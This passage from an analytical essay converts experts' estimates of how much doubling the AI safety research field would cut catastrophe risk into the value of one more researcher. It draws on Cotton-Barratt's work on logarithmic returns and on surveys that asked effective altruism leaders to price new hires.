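Under linear returns, every newcomer is worth the same, so m is exactly D/N, or 20 microdooms in the example. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of paying people to haul rubbish out of a backyard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed, though a commenter objected that only so many trucks fit in a backyard. AI safety research doesn't look much like that, but people divide by N when they split the value of a doubling evenly among the newcomers, and 80,000 Hours does the same in its scoring tables.

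The conversion factor, N × m ÷ D, is 1 for linear returns and about 1.44 for logarithmic ones. A commenter on the same post defined tractability as the value of one more unit of resources, times the resources already in use, divided by the value of solving the whole problem. 80,000 Hours defines it by the effect of doubling the resources. Under logarithmic returns, the commenter's definition gives a figure about 1.44 times as high, so anyone who reuses a tractability score needs to know which definition produced it.

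### A constant share of the risk per doubling

Many people find it more natural to say that a doubling would cut the risk by a tenth than to give the cut in percentage points. The commenter who corrected the prospective researcher suggested a relative cut of 5–10% for each doubling of quality-adjusted cumulative effort.

If each doubling multiplies the risk by 0.9, the risk with n researchers is 20% × 0.9^log2(n/N). Adding one researcher is 0.00144 of a doubling, so by this formula the risk falls by 30.4 microdooms. At the lower end of the commenter's range, a 5% cut per doubling, it would fall by 14.8 microdooms.

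A tenth of 20% is 2 percentage points, so doubling the field has the same effect as before, but the next researcher is worth slightly more than the 28.8 of the absolute version. This is because each new researcher on the relative curve removes a share of the remaining risk, and that risk is higher at the start of the doubling than at the end.

Over one doubling the two versions are nearly indistinguishable. Further out they part:

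| Doublings | Researchers | Risk if each doubling removes 2 points | Risk if each doubling removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 16% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 0% | 7.0% |

The absolute version brings the risk to zero after ten doublings and below zero after an eleventh, so it can only hold over a limited range. The relative version never reaches zero, which makes it safer for large extrapolations.

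Cotton-Barratt's work also provides a basis for the relative version. In the first post, Cotton-Barratt recommends a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, for someone who knows nothing about a problem's difficulty except that the effort so far has failed. Under that distribution, the chance that the problem is still unsolved falls by the same share with every doubling of effort. Cotton-Barratt points out that it also implies the problem is certainly solvable, which may be false.

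Research may be unable to remove some of the risk. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post on errors in back-of-the-envelope estimates, doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the danger from rogue AI agents to about zero. Suppose research can affect only 10 of the 20 points of risk, and each doubling of the field removes a fifth of what remains of those 10. The first doubling still removes 2 points, but the next researcher is now worth 32.2 microdooms, and the risk never falls below 10%.

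| Curve | Halving effect (H) | Next researcher | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 point | 20 microdooms | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 2 points | 28.8 microdooms | 1.44 |
| A tenth of the risk per doubling | 2.2 points | 30.4 microdooms | 1.52 |
| A fifth of the reachable 10 points per doubling | 2.5 points | 32.2 microdooms | 1.61 |

All four curves start from a 20% risk and have a doubling effect of 2 points, so an expert who answers only the doubling question could believe any of them. The halving effect tells them apart in principle. In practice, an expert who can tell 2 points from 2.2 is hard to imagine, and the choice among the last three curves changes the answer by little more than a tenth. (Other curves can give quite different factors.)

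### From researchers to researcher-years

The conversion also works for resources measured in units other than people. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt measures resources by the total that will have gone into the problem by the time the world needs a solution, and treats the value of one more unit as inversely proportional to that total.

The matched questions in the previous section used a total of 15,000 researcher-years. If doubling that total would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, one more researcher-year is worth 1.44 × 2 ÷ 15,000 percentage points, or about 1.9 microdooms. A researcher who stays for all ten years is worth about 19 microdooms.

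That is a third less than the 28.8 microdooms for one of 1,000 researchers, because doubling the total spreads the same D of 2 points over 1,500 extra people instead of 1,000.

If the expert meant that doubling the *headcount* for ten years would cut the risk by 2 points, the total rises from 15,000 to 25,000, which is only 0.74 of a doubling. A full doubling would then be worth 2 ÷ 0.74, or 2.7 points, and a researcher-year 2.6 microdooms. For any increase, D is the expert's answer divided by the number of doublings the increase covers, log2(new total ÷ old total).

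### When the baseline is uncertain

The matched questions specify N for the expert. Someone deciding whether to join the real field doesn't know N, because the total effort depends on how fast the field grows and how soon powerful AI arrives.

Suppose the eventual field is equally likely to have 500 or 5,000 people, and doubling it would cut the risk by 2 percentage points in either case. Putting the average size, 2,750, into the logarithmic formula gives 10.5 microdooms for one more researcher. But one more researcher is worth 57.7 microdooms in a field of 500 and 5.8 in a field of 5,000. The average of these values is 31.7, about three times the estimate based on the average size.

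The 31.7 is right. What matters to the newcomer is the average benefit across the possible worlds, and benefit is proportional to 1/N. The correct calculation averages 1/N:

- average of 1/N = (1/500 + 1/5,000) ÷ 2 = 0.0011
- 1 ÷ average N = 1/2,750 ≈ 0.00036

Averaging the field size N before converting gives too much weight to the large field, where one more person hardly matters. For this conversion, the uncertain field is equivalent to one of about 909 people.

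A tenfold spread is plausible. For the 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt asked five researchers how much more total work AI safety would get if AI arrived in 20 to 70 years instead of within 20. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. For this reason, the paper recommends working with expected values of 1 divided by total resources. It also warns that its results depend quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

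Uncertainty about D is easier to handle when N is known, because m is then proportional to D, so the expert's average D gives the right m. In the reverse conversion, D is proportional to N, so if m is fixed and N is uncertain, the ordinary average of N gives the right D.

The conversion is harder when D and N vary together. A small N might mean that AI arrived early, before extra researchers could finish anything useful. If a doubling is worth only 1 point with 500 people but 3 points with 5,000, the average D is still 2 points, yet one more researcher is worth 18.8 microdooms instead of 31.7. An expert who expects such a link should give a doubling effect for each scenario, convert each one separately, and then average the results.

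## When logarithmic returns hold and when they fail

The factor of 1.44 is right only if returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt gave two arguments in 2014 that they are, one about a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows and the other about a field with many different problems. The arguments rely on different premises, so you can reject one and keep the other.

### A single problem of unknown difficulty

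Cotton-Barratt begins with problems that people need to solve only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. The argument has three premises:

1. Effort achieves nothing until it reaches a critical level, the problem's difficulty, and then it solves the whole problem.
2. Nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten.
3. People's uncertainty is smooth, so no level of difficulty is much more likely than slightly higher or lower levels.

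On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of effort covers the same distance. If the critical level of effort is about equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale, every doubling has about the same chance of reaching it.

The second premise doesn't hold for many ordinary tasks. For example, someone who has proofread shorter texts can estimate well how much work a long book will take. Research is harder to estimate because a single sub-question can account for nearly all the difficulty, and solving the others reveals little about it. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests assigning no more than 30% probability to any tenfold range of difficulty.

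Suppose the difficulty could be anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with the probability even on a logarithmic scale. That is three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings, so each doubling has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. If the first 10,000 researcher-years fail, only two orders of magnitude remain, and the chance per doubling rises to about 15%. If a solution would remove the whole of a 20% risk, the next doubling is worth 3 percentage points. (This example narrowly fails the 30% test, since each tenfold range starts with a third of the probability, but the cut-off is adjustable.)

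Failure makes the next doubling look better in this example because the example assumes that a solution exists. In the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the post that sets out the argument, Cotton-Barratt recommends multiplying the value of the work by the current probability that the problem is solvable. If that probability starts at 50%, each doubling initially has a 5% chance of success. After 10,000 failed researcher-years, the probability that the problem is solvable drops to 40%, and the chance of success per doubling rises to 6%.

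Nobody's uncertainty is perfectly even, and it can't be even over an unlimited range, because the probabilities would not add up to one. The flat approximation is never off by much more than a factor of two in the central range of the bell-shaped curve that Cotton-Barratt uses as an illustration, but it is less accurate towards the ends.

An expert who ignores this uncertainty can badly misjudge the value of doubling the field. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) warns against arguing that the world is not on track to solve a problem but would solve it with one more push. Suppose an expert's best guess is that the problem needs 15,000 researcher-years, and the field will otherwise supply 10,000. Doubling then looks certain to succeed, although its chance of success in the example is 15%. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also mislead in the other direction.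 If the guess were 50,000 researcher-years, doubling would look useless but would still have a 15% chance of success.

### A field of many problems

In the single-problem argument, only the *expected* benefit is logarithmic. What people would actually see is no benefit at all, followed by a sudden solution. Cotton-Barratt makes the other argument about progress that people could watch happening, in a field with many problems that aren't too similar. It also has three premises:

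1. The problems' difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
2. Harder problems are not consistently more valuable, or less valuable, than easier ones.
3. No one solution is worth far more than the next best.

Imagine a field with ten problems that take about 10 researcher-years each, ten that take about 100 and ten that take about 1,000. Solving all the easy ones takes 100 researcher-years, the middle ones 1,000 and the hard ones 10,000. By the second premise, each group yields about the same benefit. Each equal gain in benefit therefore takes about ten times as much effort as the last, so returns are logarithmic.

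People don't always work on the easiest problem first. If they knew everything, they would start with the problems that offered the most benefit for the effort, and Cotton-Barratt finds that returns are still roughly logarithmic in a central range. People who knew nothing might work on every problem at once, and returns would diminish more slowly. In a spreadsheet model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Under logarithmic returns, it would be 2.

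The gap arises because, as people solve problems, they concentrate on the few that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in real fields, where more work usually raises more questions.

AI safety could fit either argument. Chen and colleagues had AI agents repair ten model faults, which look like separate problems with separate benefits. But if avoiding catastrophe depends on one breakthrough, the third premise fails, and Cotton-Barratt suggests using the single-problem model instead.

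Other mixtures of opportunities lead to other curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post, derives the curve for a funder who always takes the most cost-effective opportunity left. Suppose the amount the funder could spend at or above a given level of cost-effectiveness follows a power law. If doubling the required cost-effectiveness halves that amount, returns are logarithmic. If doubling it cuts the amount to a quarter, benefits grow with the square root of spending, so returns diminish more slowly.

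The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has used both kinds of curve, according to the same post. It assumed logarithmic returns by default for its own grants. For GiveWell, which recommends charities, it assumed in 2021 that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375. With logarithmic returns, the power would be 1. Commenting on the post, Cotton-Barratt still favoured the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding research breakthroughs, but thought the power law might suit *funding* research, since there could be many mediocre projects to pay for.

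### Evidence from older fields

If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be steady over time. Cotton-Barratt looks for this pattern in several places. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and inferred logarithmic returns. New drug approvals in the United States rose roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. This fits logarithmic returns if firms learn in proportion to what they produce and the savings from separate improvements multiply. In surveys, quality of life also rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

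*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* adds an example from mathematics. Mathematicians proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their number grew exponentially. This pattern dates from before AI systems began proving major results.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a steady rate of progress could have other causes. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the drug figures may not be entirely due to companies having already found the easiest drugs. The results also depend on what people count. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic rule held except in each discipline's early phases, where a square-root rule seemed to fit better, and the relationship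 fluctuated strongly. When Wagner-Döbler instead counted new formulas and theorems in mathematics, returns were constant or even increasing.

AI safety is a young field, so the square-root rule may be the better guide. But nobody knows whether the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress, let alone of how much less likely a catastrophe has become.

Where a field has a measurable result, its record can replace an expert's answer to the doubling question. Cotton-Barratt imagines that medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% of growth would then add 0.6 months, and a doubling about 14 months. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe.

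### The 2015 model of early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses the logarithmic assumption to compare safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. One more unit of work is worth less the more effort a problem will eventually receive, so work on AI that arrives early has an advantage because other people have less time to contribute.

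To see how large the advantage might be, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI ÷ probability of late AI | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Eventual effort on late AI ÷ eventual effort on early AI | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
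| Past effort on late AI ÷ past effort on early AI | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so one more unit of work on early AI would be worth about three times as much as a unit on late AI. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and the highest 153. The lowest estimates may not all have come from one person, nor the highest, but Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The researchers had discussed only the probabilities before giving their numbers.

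The paper's first model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. The second assumes that work attracts more work, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The value of one more unit then depends on past effort rather than eventual effort. With the medians, work on early AI becomes only about two-thirds as valuable as work on late AI. Cotton-Barratt regards the models as opposite extremes and expects the truth to lie between them.

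The same choice affects the value of a researcher. In the matched questions, 5,000 researcher-years of work had already been done, and the total would eventually reach 15,000. If doubling the total would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, an extra researcher-year is worth 1.9 microdooms when it attracts no further work, and about 5.8 when it raises all later totals in the same proportion.

Cotton-Barratt warns that these models' results depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns, the value of one more unit of effort falls with the square root of total effort. The median ratio of 10 in the table then counts as only 3.2. This lowers the first model's result from 3.3 to about 1, which removes the case for favouring early AI even though the researchers' estimates haven't changed.

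### How far tractability can vary

80,000 Hours' scoring tables let solvability, or tractability, vary by a factor of 10,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that a factor of 100 is usually enough. Doubling the resources for a problem at the upper end would almost certainly solve it, and people rarely find such a problem that is also important and still unsolved.

The lower end, a 1% chance per doubling, comes from the rule of thumb used earlier to test the expert's smaller figure. The rule is that a thousandfold increase in resources would give most solvable problems a better than 10% chance of being solved. The post's 2022 examples are starting a colony on Mars and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

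Cotton-Barratt reached a similar view using k, a measure of tractability that depends on the logarithm of how many times effort must multiply. If effort must grow a millionfold instead of tenfold for the same chance of success, k falls by only a factor of six. A problem can still be hopeless if the chance of success is close to zero however much effort grows, as with building a perpetual motion machine. For problems that may be solvable but not soon, such as sending people to other stars, Cotton-Barratt multiplies k by a correction factor close to zero.

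Commenters on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* disagreed about the lower end of the range. One argued that a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem probably has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, since some trick might work. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had run out of methods and couldn't learn new ones. This disagreement also applies to AI safety, where some people think nobody has a promising approach to the core problem.

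Another commenter asked whether the post was assuming its conclusion. The reply was that the post assumes tractability changes little as a problem becomes less neglected, and derives the hundredfold range from that. The argument therefore can't be used as evidence for logarithmic returns, though it can help identify an implausible answer to the doubling question. At a 20% risk, the range for that answer runs from 0.2 percentage points to all 20.

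### Objections to neglectedness

Arepo's essay *Against neglectedness*, which objected to the cancelling terms in 80,000 Hours' formula, also questions whether returns reliably diminish. A larger field may benefit from economies of scale or be able to take on riskier projects. Early researchers may have to do groundwork before anyone can tell which problems are easy. People may also choose badly what to work on. Arepo found that only four of the 76 animal charities on a Wikipedia list for the UK seemed to focus on factory farming, which Arepo expected most readers to consider by far the most important near-term cause in animal welfare.

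A commenter answered that returns diminish even if people choose at random, because some will take the best opportunities by chance. That seems right for a newcomer who chooses well, since fewer good opportunities remain, but returns would decline much less for a newcomer who also chooses at random.

*Against neglectedness* gives AI alignment as a possible example of a problem where almost all the value comes when the last piece is in place. Every piece is then equally necessary, so Arepo concludes that every contribution has equal value and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. This argument holds if the field is certain to finish. If powerful AI might arrive first, contributions matter only as much as they raise the chance of finishing in time, which again depends on how difficult the problem is.

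Dividing the effect of a doubling evenly understates the value of the first addition, as an example in another comment on the essay shows. Villagers who have each received $2,000 gain 3 units of wellbeing from the next $1,000 and 2 units from the $1,000 after that. Doubling their money therefore brings 5 units, and half of that is 2.5, which in this case is only a sixth less than the 3 units the first $1,000 brings.

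The formula also fails in an empty field, because twice zero is zero. Commenters defending 80,000 Hours accepted this but thought it rarely mattered, since most people add a small amount to an existing field. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues more generally that if people define the three factors so that they multiply exactly to the expected value, the factors stop working as rules of thumb, which is what made them useful.

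finm adds that it can be wrong to multiply average scores when the factors depend on each other. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, the risk is 38% and doubling the field removes a hundredth of it. If it's easy, the risk is 2% and doubling removes 19% of it. The average risk is 20% and the average share removed is 10%, which suggests a doubling effect of 2 percentage points. In fact doubling removes 0.38 points in either case.

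Some people doubt that AI safety has reached diminishing returns. According to the reference entry *diminishing returns*, Michael Dickens has argued that work on existential risk shows no detectable diminishing returns. If so, returns could be close to linear, and the conversion factor would be 1 instead of 1.44.

### How much the curve matters

Many of these disagreements come down to one number. Suppose the benefit from N researchers is proportional to N to the power a. One more researcher adds a/N of the existing benefit, and doubling adds 2^a − 1 times that benefit. The conversion factor is therefore

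N × m ÷ D = a ÷ (2^a − 1)

The table applies this to a field of 1,000 in which doubling would cut the risk by 2 percentage points.

| Benefit from N researchers | a | Conversion factor | Next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N² | 2 | 0.67 | 13 microdooms |
| Proportional to N | 1 | 1 | 20 microdooms |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 0.625 | 1.15 | 23 microdooms |
| Proportional to the square root of N | 0.5 | 1.21 | 24 microdooms |
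| Logarithmic | approaches 0 | 1.44 | 29 microdooms |
| A constant minus c/N | −1 | 2 | 40 microdooms |

The value of the next researcher changes by a factor of three between strongly increasing and steeply diminishing returns. It changes by a fifth between the logarithmic and square-root rules, which historical data can barely distinguish.

The choice of curve matters far more over several doublings. Five doublings would lower the risk by 10 points under the logarithmic curve and by 22.5 points under the square-root curve, which is more than the initial risk of 20 points.

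None of these curves comes close to fitting the answers of the expert who valued a doubling at 2 percentage points and the next researcher at 1 microdoom. Those answers imply a conversion factor of 0.05, so a would have to be about 7. The existing thousand researchers would then have lowered the risk by only 0.014 percentage points together, while the next thousand would lower it by 2. A hundredfold difference between the expert's two answers after a logarithmic conversion would require a to be above 9.

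### Very small fields

Increasing returns are most plausible when a field is new. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes how the first people in a field have to build up knowledge without mentors, set up organisations staffed by beginners, and persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of. If this takes up all of the first 15 people's work, adding one person to a field of ten produces no useful work, while doubling it to 20 produces five people's worth, so the conversion factor from doubling the field to adding one person is zero.

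A commenter on the post suggested that people should state how large an investment they have in mind when they score a problem, because a small investment may achieve nothing where a large one would do well. This is also a good reason to ask experts about a specific expansion of the field as well as about adding one person.

The logarithmic curve can't describe the very start of a field. If each halving of the field adds 2 percentage points of risk, the risk would be about 40% with only one researcher and would rise without limit as the number of researchers fell to zero.

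AI safety is probably past this stage. In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill said that returns follow an S-curve, rising at first while people work out how to contribute, but that the AI field had already built its infrastructure. Arepo disagreed in a 2021 comment, arguing that AI research was still at the beginning of the curve. Nobody was building anything like a dangerous AI, Arepo said, so papers only led to more papers. Researchers can now test their methods on powerful systems, so that reason is out of date. A new specialism within AI safety could still have all the problems of a tiny field.

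Individual teams can also have increasing returns when the field as a whole doesn't, because a larger team can work more efficiently even as all the teams together run short of good problems. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns in some ranges and at least constant returns elsewhere, so some groups would have benefited from growing.

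### Sequential and duplicated work

Some research has to happen in order, however many people are available. Suppose a safety programme contains 6,000 researcher-years of work that people can share out, plus a chain of experiments that takes five years regardless. With 1,000 researchers, the programme takes 11 years. Doubling them to 2,000 shortens it to eight years, while adding one researcher to the original 1,000 saves about two days.

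If every year of delay adds the same amount of risk, the benefit is a constant minus c/N, so the conversion factor is 2. The five-year chain of sequential work doesn't affect this factor because adding researchers can't shorten it. But it does limit the benefit of growth, since even an unlimited number of researchers would save only six years. Sequential work is therefore a reason to give a lower answer to the doubling question, relative to the one-researcher question, than the logarithmic curve suggests.

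Cotton-Barratt's other comment on finm's post supports thinking in terms of time. Extra work on a problem often leads to an earlier solution rather than determining whether anyone ever finds one. The main exception is a problem with a deadline, which AI safety may have. If AI arrives in four years, the programme above fails however many researchers there are, and both answers should be zero.

Duplication also makes returns diminish faster. Suppose 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 equally promising ideas at random, without talking to each other. They will try about 632 of the ideas. The 1,001st researcher would have a 37% chance of picking an untried idea, and a second 1,000 researchers would add only about 233 ideas in total, so the conversion factor is about 1.6. With only 200 ideas, the first 1,000 researchers would try more than 99% of them, and the factor would rise to about 5.

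Trying an idea twice is sometimes worthwhile. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone who doesn't know whether an approach has failed because it's wrong or because the problem is hard. In the model, it can make sense for this person to return to an abandoned approach, which they would never do if they knew how hard the problem was.

### Near saturation

Random duplication produces a curve of the form 1 − e^(−kN), which flattens as the field runs out of things to do. Its conversion factor is kN ÷ (1 − e^(−kN)), which is about 5 when kN is 5. The factor has no upper limit in principle.

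The conversion factor has an upper limit in practice because risk can't exceed 100%. If the risk is 20% today, existing researchers can't have removed more than 80 percentage points. At kN = 5, the field has already achieved more than 99% of what it ever could, so doubling it would cut the risk by at most about 0.54 points, and an answer of 2 points is impossible. If doubling does cut the risk by 2 points, the largest conversion factor this curve allows is about 3.8, which makes the next researcher worth 76 microdooms.

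A looser limit applies to any curve with diminishing returns. If 1,000 researchers have removed at most 80 points, they are worth at most 800 microdooms each on average, and the next one can't be worth more than that. This limit is 40 times the 20 microdooms you get by dividing 2 points by 1,000. The next researcher could reach it only if every existing researcher had been equally valuable and returns collapsed soon after the next one joined.

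### Known thresholds

The expert's two answers have the opposite problem, since the next researcher is worth too *little* compared with the doubling. A threshold can explain that if people know roughly where it is. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a COVID vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease emerged. Going from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't solve the problem, because distributing doses to billions of people costs far more than that, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would give an appreciable chance. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as an assumption made from ignorance, which people should drop when they understand how a problem works.

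Cotton-Barratt gives two cases where logarithmic returns fail. If a task includes a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of effort, nobody can finish it with fewer, however lucky they are with the rest. And if a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that level. Returns may still be roughly logarithmic well above the first level and well below the second.

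Suppose the expert's uncertainty about the threshold is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1,500 researchers. To get a conversion factor of 0.05, the expert has to be 90% sure that the threshold is between about 1,190 and 1,900. If the 90% range is instead 470 to 4,700, a factor of ten, the conversion factor is 1.27. So an expert who doesn't know the difficulty of AI safety to within a factor of ten can't use a threshold to defend both answers.

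## What published surveys and estimates imply

The expert with the two clashing answers is hypothetical, and no survey seems to have asked the same real experts both questions about AI risk. The closest survey is 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), which questioned people at 17 organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. Some of the organisations worked on AI risk, but the questions were about the organisations themselves.

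80,000 Hours asked the leaders how much money they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work for them or anyone else for the next three years. The median was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. It also asked how much more good their organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants, adjusted for quality. The median answers from 18 people were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants.

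Doubling the applicant pool doesn't double the staff, so the 40% can't be converted into the value of one more person. The funding answer is more useful because the leaders also put a dollar value on their hires. If an organisation with 20 staff and a three-year budget of $6 million could do 28% more good by doubling that budget, then on a logarithmic curve an extra $1 million would let it do 6.2% more. A leader who values a senior hire at $1 million is therefore implying that the person accounts for about 6% of the organisation's work. The average employee accounts for 5%, so the two medians are broadly consistent.

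Some leaders wanted more than $10 million, which would equal 40% of the same organisation's work. That's hard to believe for a typical senior hire, but it would be reasonable in an organisation ten times the size. 80,000 Hours kept individual answers private, so outsiders can't tell which leaders gave the high figures or what the same people said about doubling.

In a separate question at the same event, 20 people guessed how many times more good a well-informed donor would do by giving away $1 billion instead of $100 million. The median guess was 4.5. If the donor's money were the only money available, this would mean that benefits grow with spending to the power 0.65, which gives a conversion factor of 1.14. But the donor would be adding to what others already give. If others provide about $210 million, logarithmic returns also produce a ratio of 4.5, and the conversion factor is 1.44.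 The question didn't specify how much others give, so the median guess is consistent with both curves.

80,000 Hours reports that many people answered one of the trickier survey questions with 1/x instead of x. An analyst who didn't notice the error would think these respondents held strange beliefs.

### What leaders would pay for one person

80,000 Hours asked about hires again the next year and published the results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). This time, it asked leaders to imagine a typical recent hire stopping work for three years. The median amount they wanted in compensation rose to $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one, based on 27 and 26 answers respectively. Nine of the 27 wanted at least $10 million for a senior hire.

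The senior median may have tripled without anyone changing their mind. The 2017 question was about a person becoming available later, and the 2018 question was about losing someone already in the job. The respondents also weren't all the same, and 80,000 Hours warns that reading the earlier results may have influenced some of them.

The 2018 survey also asked directly about adding one researcher. The question was how much Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, should pay to immediately add someone to the community who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million. A tenth were below about $350,000, and a tenth were above about $8.2 million.

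The question didn't specify the size of the field. On a logarithmic curve, doubling a field of N researchers is worth about 0.69 × N times as much as adding one researcher, or $173 million for a field of 100 and $690 million for a field of 400. Converting those sums into a reduction in risk would require knowing what else the money could have bought. 80,000 Hours says that some respondents may have pictured cuts to that year's grants for the long-term future, while others may have pictured cuts to global health spending thirty years later. Two people who agreed on how much a researcher would reduce risk could therefore give very different prices.

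Leaders were asked how many years late two people as good as their last hire could arrive and still be worth as much as that one hire arriving on time. The median answer was two years. A few respondents said they had given the second person hardly any weight because they needed only one employee with those skills, but the question was meant to cover people who could work anywhere in the community. Someone who makes the same mistake about doubling the AI safety field will picture a second copy of every current researcher, and will value that less than a thousand new people with skills the field lacks.

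### High prices and slow hiring

Readers of these surveys wondered why the organisations don't hire much faster if a recent hire is worth millions. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) estimates that there are roughly 20 to 40 openings a year across all the organisations, and that any one application has an under 10% chance of success.

80,000 Hours thinks it pretty likely that the leaders' estimates were wrong, since most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on them. But it gives three reasons why a leader could honestly name a high price and still hire slowly.

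One reason is that subtracting the cost of management can turn small differences in output into large differences in value. In 80,000 Hours' example, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and $0. The best candidate produces 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much.

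The same example can illustrate our two questions. Suppose an organisation of three people could double by hiring all three candidates. The doubling would be worth $60,000 and the first hire $50,000, so the conversion factor is 3 × 50 ÷ 60, or 2.5. A leader with these candidates would pay up to $50,000 for the first hire but only $10,000 for the other two combined. These valuations are consistent if later hires can be worth less than the first.

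Another reason is that leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. If a search takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000 (80,000 Hours' illustrative figure), an existing employee is worth $100,000 more than an otherwise identical stranger. Leaders' answers about a recent hire include that sum, but an estimate of the value of one more researcher in the field should exclude it unless the researcher arrives already trained.

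The last reason is that these organisations may have little use for more money. If an organisation can raise funds whenever it wants to expand, its leader will ask for a huge sum to make up for losing a hire. If extra donations become half as useful, that sum doubles for every employee, even though their work hasn't changed. High survey answers would then reflect how little extra money helps these organisations rather than how much their employees contribute.

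80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question to address some of these problems. It asks an organisation's leader to imagine a genie who offers either to create a new applicant or to give $X to whichever organisations the leader nominates. The new applicant would be better than the next-best applicant by as much as the last hire seemed to be. Hiring them takes nobody away from another employer, and the money can go where it is most useful. But the leader would be valuing only the applicant's advantage over the next-best applicant, which is much less than the value of an extra person.

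How much less became clearer in 2024. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders and had them price a hire in three ways. The average answers were:

| What respondents priced | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first-choice applicant instead of the second choice | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| Filling the role instead of leaving it empty | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |
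| Someone with the same lifetime potential joining the community | $2,040,000 | $7,310,000 |

The highest junior figure is 23 times the lowest, even though the people and the type of hire are the same in both. The figures are still consistent, because the first row allows for replacement, the second doesn't, and the third counts a whole career, including work for other employers. These differences alone could explain a 23-fold gap between one person's answers to two loosely worded questions about "one more researcher".

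Respondents had half an hour for the survey, and some told Rethink Priorities that these questions were particularly hard to understand. A few very high answers also raised the averages well above what a typical respondent would say. Even so, the three rows are in the order one would expect from people who understood the questions. None of the rows is specifically about AI safety, and there was no question about doubling anything.

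### Pricing people and policies on one scale

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* comes closer to AI safety. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in AI grantmaking, to compare many goods. Of the 61 people who responded, the blogger kept 50 and dropped 11, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

The unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher from a training programme such as MATS. Respondents could say, for example, that creating one AI journalist was worth creating two researchers. They also valued $1 million given to a sensible grantmaker who shared their values, which allowed researchers to be priced in dollars. The median was $125,000 per researcher, a twentieth of the $2.5 million from 2018. But the 2018 figure was for someone able to get a job at one of three leading organisations, and the two surveys asked about different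 people's money.

Respondents to this survey didn't price a doubling of the field, but they did price something on a similar scale, an improvement of 5 percentage points in US AI policy. The figures that commenters quote imply that the median respondent thought this was worth $8.1 million, the same as 13 academics, 32.5 makers of good explanatory videos, or about 65 technical researchers.

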